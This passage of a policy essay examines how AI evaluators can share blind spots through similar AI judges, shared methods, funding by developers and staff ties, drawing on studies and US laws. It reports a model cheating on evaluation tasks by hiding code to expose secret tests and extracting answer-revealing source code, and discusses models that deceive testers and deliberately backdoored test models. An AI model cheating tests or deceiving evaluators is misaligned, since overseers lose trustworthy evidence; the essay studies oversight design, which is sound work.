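Many evaluators now use AI models to read transcripts and score results, because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Two overseers may share mistakes even if they buy their judge models from different companies, so their methods may differ less than they believe. Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, beyond what chance would produce. According to Ghanem, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and argued that this undermines using models to oversee other models.

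The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) describes a larger study with a similar result. Across over 350 language models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that guessed at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies. Errors in the benchmark's answer key could explain part of this, because good models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, but probably not all of it.

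Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of panels of AI judges in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. The formula for the effective number of reviewers then gives an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At that correlation, adding more judges would never make the panel equivalent to more than 2.3 independent judges.

Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, which probably accounts for some of this. Ghanem describes an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% contained security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same errors. He also reports that two 2026 papers repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial common failures. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that such experiments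 are easier to run now that AI has made programs cheap to write.

Most of this evidence comes from benchmark questions and code. It is less clear whether AI judges overlap as much when they look for deception or sabotage, but an overseer has little reason to assume they don't.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government AI institutes is well placed to compare methods because its members can test the same model. So far, its joint exercises have mainly served to develop methods. The UK AI Security Institute says the July 2025 exercise aimed to advance ways of testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Using the same tools makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the exercise a weak second opinion on a model, especially as the lead institutes also ran the models.

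AISI also gives away Inspect, the testing software it released in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, a model's use of tools and scoring by other models, and in November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations. A small institute can start testing much sooner with these than by writing its own, but any scoring error in Inspect can then affect its results along with those of every other user.

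A joint exercise could develop methods and still provide separate opinions if each institute first tested the model alone, with its own questions and tools, and submitted its results before seeing anyone else's. The institutes could then work through their differences together to learn which conclusions depended on the method. Agreement between them would also be stronger evidence than it is now.

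### Three time horizons for one model

One scoring decision can change a result greatly. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% AISI used. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

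METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several important long tasks and left a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate of over 270 hours. More than one of these choices is defensible. Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model can do the task as set, but someone worried about what a model could achieve by breaking the rules might prefer to count it as success.

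The choice did not change METR's overall verdict, because METR considered none of the three figures robust. Instead, it used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. But a regulator with a fixed threshold of, say, 100 hours would have reached opposite verdicts from the same test runs, depending on which figure it used. And when METR's own method failed to produce a robust figure, METR relied partly on the developer's evidence, which other overseers may also rely on.

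METR published all three figures, so readers could see how much the result depended on the scoring rule. If every overseer had used METR's usual rule and published only the first figure, their agreement on 11 hours would have looked like confirmation.

### How a requirement could work

A regulator could begin by asking each overseer to propose, before an assessment, a threat model, a way of drawing out the model's abilities and a way of analysing the results. It would send back proposals that duplicated each other. Littlewood and colleagues show mathematically that it is better to spread the work evenly when methods are about equally good. For example, splitting five reviews among three such methods as two, two and one is better than three, one and one. But nobody knows which AI evaluation methods are equally good, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum standard of competence to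 avoid requiring a method only because it is unusual.

The regulator could itself become a common cause of failure. If its list of threats omits one, every overseer working from the list may miss it too. Each overseer should therefore spend part of its time on questions it chooses itself. Regulators could also pay for ideas from people they don't usually consult, as AISI did in November 2024 when it offered bounties for new evaluations.

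Secret test sets make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but they don't ensure that overseers test for different things. Two teams that have read the same research may write similar tests without communicating, much as Knight and Leveson's students made similar mistakes. Each overseer could submit its tests to the regulator, which could look for gaps and overlaps without showing one team's tests to another.

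Requiring at least one overseer to reach its main findings without an AI judge would be better than only banning all overseers from using the same one. Models from different companies can be so similar that overseers could easily comply with the ban without achieving much. The Gradient Institute recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and judges with meaningfully different training. Fixed rules can reliably establish whether an agent opened a forbidden file, but they can't recognise a misleading explanation. People can, though they are slow and have shared biases of their own. They could concentrate on a random sample of transcripts and on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases where all the AI judges agree. The Gradient Institute suggests treating agreement in such cases as a possible warning sign.

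Requiring overseers to use different kinds of evidence has a precedent in airliner design. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that aircraft often have instruments that estimate speed or height by different physical principles. In AI oversight, one body might interview staff and read incident records while another tests the model. A model that recognises tests could deceive the testing body without affecting the other.

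Evaluators often lack the time for this. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator with so little time will probably run the tests it already has, so a rule requiring different methods would also need to guarantee longer access.

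### Measuring overlap with planted faults

A regulator can check whether two methods miss different faults by planting known faults, as in the railway experiment. This is more direct than reading descriptions of the methods, which can't settle the question. The regulator could train a copy of a model to write insecure code whenever its prompt contains a certain phrase, or add fake records of misbehaviour to the logs that overseers examine. Each overseer would search without talking to the others, and the regulator would record which faults each one missed.

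Suppose there are 100 planted faults and two overseers miss 30 each, including 13 that both miss. If they failed independently, we would expect both to miss 9, so the ratio of actual to expected joint misses is 1.4. But with only 100 faults, chance alone could easily produce anything from 5 to 13 joint misses. With 400 faults and the same miss rates and ratio, there would be 52 joint misses instead of the expected 36, which would very rarely happen by chance. Nobody is likely to build 400 sabotaged models, but planting 400 false log entries is much more practical, so overlap will be easier to measure for reviews of records than for tests of models.

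Planted faults are also limited to those that somebody has already thought of, so they won't expose a blind spot that the regulator and the overseers share. Basing the faults on real incidents, as the railway researchers did, reduces this problem. Overseers might also learn to recognise planted faults, particularly if the regulator reuses them.

### A small common core

The strongest practical objection to all this is that results from different methods are hard to compare. If each overseer uses its own tests, nobody can easily say whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's, or whether one company's model is safer than another's. A developer that gets an unwelcome result can blame the test. (A later section weighs the cost of conflicting verdicts.)

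A small core of shared tests would address most of the drawbacks of requiring different methods. Every overseer would run the core tests under the same token limits and scoring rules, but spend most of its time on tests that the others do not run. The core results would allow comparisons between models and over time. They would also reveal when an overseer had set something up badly, because its results would differ from everyone else's.

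The core has to stay small. Developers will learn what it contains and may train their models to do well on it, so a good result on the core should never be enough to clear a model. The core could also make the overseers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. Overseers could lose some of their diversity in the same way if they adjusted their tools until they all got the expected core results.

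Standards for the conditions of an evaluation carry less risk than standards for its content, because they let evaluators choose their own methods. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest and how the evaluation took place. It says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, which lets readers see that SecureBio's four were too few. A regulator could also require evaluators to report the token limit, the judge and how they treated cheating, so that readers could see why two results differ.

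Keeping overseers apart also makes it harder for them to catch shared misunderstandings. Airbus had used diverse software in several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because the rules would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch errors in the requirements. AI overseers who never speak to each other could likewise all work from the same misunderstanding of what a safeguard is supposed to do. Letting them confer only after they have submitted their findings separately would keep most of the benefit of talking, but they might then have little time to run new tests before the release.

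## Who selects and pays the evaluators

Evaluators who use different methods can still miss the same faults if they all hope for another contract from the same developer, because this gives them all a reason to soften their findings.

### Four powers over an evaluator

A company may pay its evaluator, select it, set the scope of its work, or end its contract, including by not renewing it. People often conflate these four powers. Payment gets most of the attention, but it gives a company much less influence without the other three.

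Industry can fund evaluators without making them depend on the company they are judging, as in the review of new medicines in the United States. Since 1992, as Kalkar and colleagues describe, drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their clinical trials. The FDA assigns the reviewers, so a company that dislikes them can't hire friendlier ones. The FDA also decides what evidence the reviewers need and keeps the fee whatever they conclude.

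The FDA still depends on the industry as a whole. Congress has to renew the industry's fees every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with drug companies beforehand. If that makes its reviewers lenient, they are likely to be lenient towards every company.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the power to select and pay evaluators affects what they report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

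The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

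The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
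- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some of those plants without telling the auditors that this might happen.

Where plants hired their own auditors, almost 85% of the auditors' readings were within the legal limit, compared with 56% of the back-check readings. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, while 19% of the back-check readings did. Under the reformed system, the gap between auditors and back-checks in the overall share of readings within the limit shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5.

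These figures imply that auditors hired by the plants missed roughly 65% of the readings that broke the limit, while assigned auditors missed about 14%. Both are probably underestimates, because any false alarms would have offset some of the misses. A second auditor hired by the same plant would probably have given the regulator a similar false number.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported more pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

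Average pollution in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. Gujarat's regulator punishes violations, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. AI developers would have less reason to respond to honest reports if no regulator acted on them.

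Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would be a weak deterrent, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning customers. They also have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further. Higher pay alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement, since the fee rose by about 21,000 rupees while honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 more. A law that copied only the central fund might not produce the same results.

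AI evaluation also lacks some of the conditions that made the reforms workable. A plant's emissions have a true value, and the auditors and the colleges measured them with the same technology and procedures. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how likely a model is to deceive its users. Paying evaluators for each planted fault they find would reward them only for finding known kinds of fault. An AI evaluator also needs the developer's cooperation to see most of the evidence, even if its income is secure.

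### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency refused a bank the top rating, the bank could go to another. Many securities backed by risky loans got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings. The agencies held a government designation, so official approval of an evaluator does not remove the client's influence.

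Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that business interests can influence credit ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, and poor models of the housing market also contributed to the ratings failure.

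### Who chooses and who pays under American law

American laws and bills on AI evaluation mostly leave developers to choose and pay their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues survey the status of these laws and bills as of October 2026. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay against this arrangement, predicts that developers will select and pay their evaluators under the Connecticut and federal schemes. In the table, "by default" means that no known provision gives the power to anyone else.

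| Measure | Status | Is an assessment compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | The company, if it wants one | The company may |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026; registration by 2029 | No | The company, by default | The company, by default |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | The developer, by default | The developer, by default |
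| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026; pilot scheme | No | The company, from up to five that the state approves | The company |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, every six months | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer |
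| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No, the accord is voluntary | The company, by default | The company, by default |

California's SB 813 comes closest to addressing the conflict of interest directly. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organization (IVO) may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the results. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control and tell the state each year about relevant changes in its funding. These rules don't stop a developer that dislikes a report from hiring a different IVO next time, so an IVO with one large client will know that an unfavorable report could lose it that client.

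Under an earlier draft of the law, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law makes an audit relevant to such a case but not conclusive, which gives developers less reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of whether AI systems have the controls that state law requires. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must turn down work if a financial or business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. These rules resemble Gujarat's original safeguards, which did not stop auditors from misreporting when the plants hired them.

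Illinois imposes the strongest duty, because it will require large frontier developers to be audited. Its auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. If that only bars auditors from holding shares in a developer or doing other business with it, the developer could still pay the audit fee and decide whether to rehire the auditor. A stricter reading would also bar the fee, but the audits would then need another source of funding. New York's RAISE Act is weaker. As Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, it requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any.

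Connecticut's pilot offers companies some help in court if an approved independent verification organization (IVO) verifies their systems. The pilot allows at most five IVOs, so the state can examine each one closely, but companies can still pick the one they expect to be easiest.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill that succeeds the Great American AI Act draft, would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Congress had passed neither measure by October 2026. The earlier draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Such immunity would encourage cautious firms to enter the market, but an evaluator that the developer chose and paid would also have less to lose from a careless report.

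President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues treat the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation and worry that it will devalue independent verification. The accord may lead more companies to hire an auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court.

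### Other ways to divide the four powers

Evaluators themselves complain about the current arrangement. Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, reports in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might have to assess, and that the field has no shared rules on conflicts of interest. Several proposals would take some of the four powers away from the developer.

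| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Who sets the scope | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The developer | The developer | The developer and the evaluator | The developer |
| Regulator-ordered review | The developer | The regulator, or the developer | The regulator | The regulator |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers |
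| Public grant | Taxpayers | A government | The government and the evaluator | The government |
| Donations | Donors | The evaluator, if the developer cooperates | The evaluator and the developer | Donors, or a developer that withdraws access |
| Levy with an administrator | Developers together | The administrator | The evaluator, with an official check | The administrator |

### Reviews on a regulator's order

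Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, as an additional check on contested findings.

A power to order reviews would be simple to add to an existing regulator's powers and would cost taxpayers little. But the regulator would usually order a review because it already suspected a problem, and the faults that several overseers could miss together are the ones nobody suspects. Ordering some reviews at random, like Gujarat's back-checks, would help. A developer that appoints the reviewer also keeps much of the power that the design is meant to remove.

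### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly cleared a dangerous model would have to pay for the damage, whereas an IVO might lose some of its reputation. Insurers would therefore want to hire strict evaluators or employ their own.

Insurance and inspection have worked together before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the German inspection body TÜV to a steam boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But a boiler explosion mostly harms people nearby, and boilers failed often enough for inspectors to learn from the accidents. Koivula and Tlaie think AI would be harder to insure because the damage could be global, and that insuring it would first require clear liability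 laws.

An insurer's incentive to prevent harm is also weakest for the worst disasters, because a policy has a maximum payout. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on evaluations that removed the risk, even though the benefit to everyone else would far exceed that cost.

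Insurers may also fail together. They have little experience of serious AI accidents, so they could all use the same few risk models. If those models left out a danger, every insurer would underprice it, and none would ask its evaluators to look for it. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as a faulty agent deleting customers' data.

### Public grants and donations

Governments could pay private evaluators directly, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on developers' fees. The usual objections are that taxpayers would bear the cost and that politicians could cut a grant after an unwelcome report, much as they can cut a government tester's budget. One compromise is for government and industry to split the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and its committees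 evaluate projects independently of both.

Donors already pay for some AI evaluation. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations or risk assessments, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee. But companies have given it access to models and free tokens, and large investigations use a lot of computing power. METR's website lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, 12 of them written in partnership with developers. The other three cover the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. All the listed reports on American models therefore needed a developer's cooperation, which a developer can withdraw even though it pays no fee.

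Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the work evaluators need to do. If a small group of donors share a view of which AI risks matter, the evaluators they fund may all look for those risks and miss the same other ones, even if no donor interferes in a report. Some donors may also own shares in a developer. Evaluators can reduce these problems by publishing who funds them and capping the share of income from any one donor, though a cap is hard to keep to when few donors are interested.

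### A levy with an administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most complete separation between developers and evaluators. A law would require developers to pay into a common fund, with those whose systems need more evaluation paying more. An administrator would then choose and pay the evaluators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of American public companies, is a precedent because compulsory fees fund it.

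An IVO seeking an assignment would submit a plan stating what it would test, how, and what access it needed. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, would first reject plans that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare prices among the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the administrator would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object that an IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't name a replacement. The IVO would receive its fee as it completed agreed stages, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for reporting more failures.

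The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for repeating evaluations and retesting systems after incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This repeat work is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. A separate official body would examine a sample of evaluations, including some chosen at random, and poor work would count against an IVO in later assignments.

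*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* describes a voluntary version in which leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company in mid-2025. An independent non-profit would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a fixed period. The industry could start such a fund without a law, but it could also stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, and nobody can end a member's contract without the trustees' consent, but the board can't continue unless Meta keeps adding money.

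A compulsory levy avoids that problem, but most of the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues describe do not exist yet or have no such mandate, and there are few qualified evaluators for an administrator to choose from. The proposal would also guarantee work for evaluators, and two of its four authors, including Rumman Chowdhury, are affiliated with Humane Intelligence, a company that does evaluations. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but legislators should ask people outside the field what the fees should be.

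The most serious objection to a single fund is that it would replace the IVOs' many clients with one. If the allocation committee preferred a particular approach to evaluation, IVOs would learn to write plans that suited it, and their methods would become more alike. A government that controlled the committee could steer every evaluation in the country. Kalkar and colleagues would also place the fund's administrator inside the body that decides who qualifies as an IVO. Although they want the administrator to be governed separately, pressure on that body could affect both who qualifies and how the money is allocated.

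Random assignment among qualified IVOs would remove much of the committee's influence, and Gujarat's experience suggests that it is practical when auditors do fairly standard work. It is riskier for AI because evaluators' skills differ widely, and a lottery could give a cybersecurity case to a biology specialist. The administrator could draw lots within each speciality where several IVOs meet the standard, and leave the rest to the committee.

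For the most capable models, a regulator could also require a second evaluation, done independently of the first and paid for by a different source, such as a government or a group of donors. If the fund's committee had overlooked a whole class of risks, an evaluator that didn't need its approval might still find them. The levy could pay to reproduce the second evaluator's results afterwards, but it should not pay the second evaluator, which might then start tailoring its plans to the committee's preferences too.

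## Cooling-off rules and staff independence

Even if a developer can't choose or pay its evaluators, their staff may have worked for the developer or may hope to. Staff can link an overseer to a company in three ways, and each calls for a different rule.

| Link | How it could cause a miss | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a future job | Evaluators avoid offending a possible employer | Exit bans, which delay or limit work for the company after they leave |
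| Loyalty or shares from a past job | Evaluators trust old colleagues, or gain if the company does well | Recusal, which keeps them off the company's cases, and divestment, which makes them sell the shares |
| Shared training and beliefs | Evaluators and company staff worry about the same risks and overlook the same others | Recruitment from other fields |

A cooling-off period can weaken the first two links but not the third, because people who wait a year before changing jobs will probably still hold the same beliefs.

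### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Economists have made two opposite predictions about officials who want a job in industry. These officials might go easy on the companies that could hire them, or they might be strict to show that they know the rules well and would be useful to an employer.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the career histories of about 34,000 current and former American bank regulators from a networking website. More regulators left for the private sector in states and years with more severe enforcement. If they were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left when enforcement was strict. But Lucca and colleagues counted job moves and did not examine individual decisions, so some regulators could still have favoured a particular bank.

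Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also seem to benefit from being strict. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% later joined private law firms. Those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC had charged the chief executive. Some outcomes were weaker for lawyers who were based in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The data begin when the SEC files a case, so they can't show whether a lawyer quietly dropped one before filing.

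Patent examiners favoured their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Examiners often leave to join the law firms that file applications, and they granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted more patents to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was strongest when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

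These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how examiners treated particular future employers, while the other two studies looked mainly at overall strictness. An SEC lawyer could be tough on almost everyone and still spare one firm. The two jobs also reward different behaviour. Law firms can see which SEC lawyers fight hard in court. Supervisors usually approve a junior patent examiner's decisions without a close look, and the firm that benefits knows the examiner's name.

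AI evaluators probably have more in common with the patent examiners. They deal directly with a few companies where they might want to work, and much of what they do is confidential. But AI companies hire people who are good at breaking models. An evaluator who wants a job offer therefore has a reason to find a clever way around a safeguard, a weakness the company can fix, but less reason to recommend delaying a launch.

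Many AI evaluators work for private organisations, so research on credit analysts is also relevant. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies in which analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined. The difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and one study found that these analysts were more accurate than others overall.

### What cooling-off laws restrict

American cooling-off laws mostly let former officials take any job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, the laws focus on stopping them from trying to influence their old colleagues on someone else's behalf. Senior federal staff face a one-year ban on such contact with their former agency. They can still advise a new employer behind the scenes, as the watchdog group POGO pointed out when the SEC's former enforcement director,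 Robert Khuzami, joined a law firm. The ban makes a former official temporarily less useful to an employer, but only indirectly discourages leniency in office.

Some officials accept lower pay to avoid the ban, which applies only above a certain salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined the payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found unusually many salaries just below the threshold at 35 agencies. They estimate that 31% of staff at these agencies responded to the threshold, giving up about $11,000 each to stay below it. At the SEC, which was exempt until 2013, the pattern appeared only after the exemption ended. The 35 agencies also issued fewer and less costly rules, which fits the theory that officials are lenient toward industry, but these agencies may differ from others in ways that also affect their rules.

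State cooling-off laws changed regulators' careers more clearly than their decisions. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) used differences in when states adopted these laws to estimate their effect on electricity prices, which state commissioners regulate. The laws held down industrial prices for about three years and had no effect on household or commercial prices. Commissioners in states with these laws were less likely to move to the private sector, but they served shorter terms. Prices are an imperfect measure of how strict regulators are, because regulators eventually have to let utilities recover higher costs.

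The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, penalises an audit firm when its staff move to certain jobs at a client. If someone from the audit team becomes, say, the client's chief financial officer, the firm cannot audit that client until a one-year cooling-off period has passed. The SEC's *Employment relationships* explains that auditors must be independent in every period their report covers, so a company preparing to go public may have to consider moves made before the share sale.

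A similar rule for AI would give evaluators a reason to discourage their staff from joining the companies they assess. But a developer could use it to get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring the person who led the assessment. A large company can usually find another audit firm, whereas few organisations can replace METR. The rule would therefore need a regulator who could waive it and let a different team from the same evaluator continue.

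### Former employers and shares

Loyalty to an old employer can weaken oversight even when the employer isn't the company under review. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) studied over 19,000 SEC reviews of companies' financial statements. Many of the SEC's reviewers used to work for one of the four big accounting firms, and some reviewed statements that their old firm had audited. When the statements contained an error that the company later corrected, teams with such a reviewer were about 30% less likely to catch it. They asked fewer questions about the accounts and pushed back less on the company's answers.

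The reviewers had no financial stake in the outcome, according to a co-author's summary in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* (McCombs School of Business). The effect faded over several years, but the SEC restricts these reviewers only in their first year. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who didn't, although their sample was much smaller.

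Suppose a team with no ties catches 50% of errors (an invented figure) and a team with ties catches 35%. Two teams with ties would then both miss 42% of errors, compared with 25% for two teams without ties, even if their misses were otherwise independent. If several AI oversight bodies assign former OpenAI staff to OpenAI's models, they could similarly increase the share of errors that all of them miss.

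Recusal deals with this without losing the person's expertise. A former OpenAI engineer could still test Google's models while someone else tests OpenAI's. Because recusal affects only part of a person's work, it can also last longer than a year with little loss. A longer recusal would fit Kubic and colleagues' finding that loyalty fades slowly.

Shares need a stricter rule, because their value doesn't fade with time. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a proposal by Stosz and colleagues (2025) to recuse anyone who directly owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. But an evaluator with shares in Anthropic could still gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, which might encourage false alarms. Recusal should cover direct competitors too, but an evaluator who owns shares might then have almost nothing to work on. Selling the shares would be better, although shares in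 private companies can be hard to sell.

General ethics rules for public employees cover government testers. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, American federal law requires officials to recuse themselves during job negotiations and forbids them to represent private clients later in matters they handled in office. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies only above a salary threshold, so it would not cover lower-paid testers at the American centre. AISI's staff are civil servants, so Britain's general rules on outside jobs apply to them. Private evaluators depend more on voluntary rules, such as the conflict-of-interest questions in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1.

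A rule limited to shares would also miss some close relationships. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Curi does not suggest that the marriage affected the findings. But a board seat can create a conflict without any shares, so evaluators should disclose family members' jobs and board seats as well as their investments.

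### Evaluators who think alike

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also point to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well placed to judge what models can do.

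Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers with similar concerns, who describe "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff and warn of an intellectual "monoculture". People who share friends and ideas may agree too quickly on which dangers deserve attention. Several evaluators focused on catastrophic risks, for example, could look carefully for signs of sabotage and all miss that a product fails disabled users.

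Something similar may have happened at the SEC without anyone trading favours for jobs. An article in ProMarket found that none of the enforcement lawyers it identified from 2015 had left to do traditional work for investors who sue companies. Of those it identified from 2019, only five had done such work. The SEC could ban its lawyers from joining corporate law firms and still have few people who had worked on the investors' side of a case.

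These observations show that evaluators come from similar backgrounds, but not that they therefore miss the same faults. Shared views can also be correct, and evaluators with no opinions about AI would be hard to find and probably not very useful. Kalkar and colleagues ask only that evaluators' views not determine their findings in advance.

They also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' normal work, which would be one way to test the complaint. An oversight body could compare the faults missed by former company staff with those missed by people from other fields, such as accident investigators, hospital safety specialists and security researchers. If the two groups missed different faults, mixed teams would be worth the extra effort. New recruits would still need enough technical help to understand the evidence, preferably not only from former company staff.

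### The cost of a longer ban

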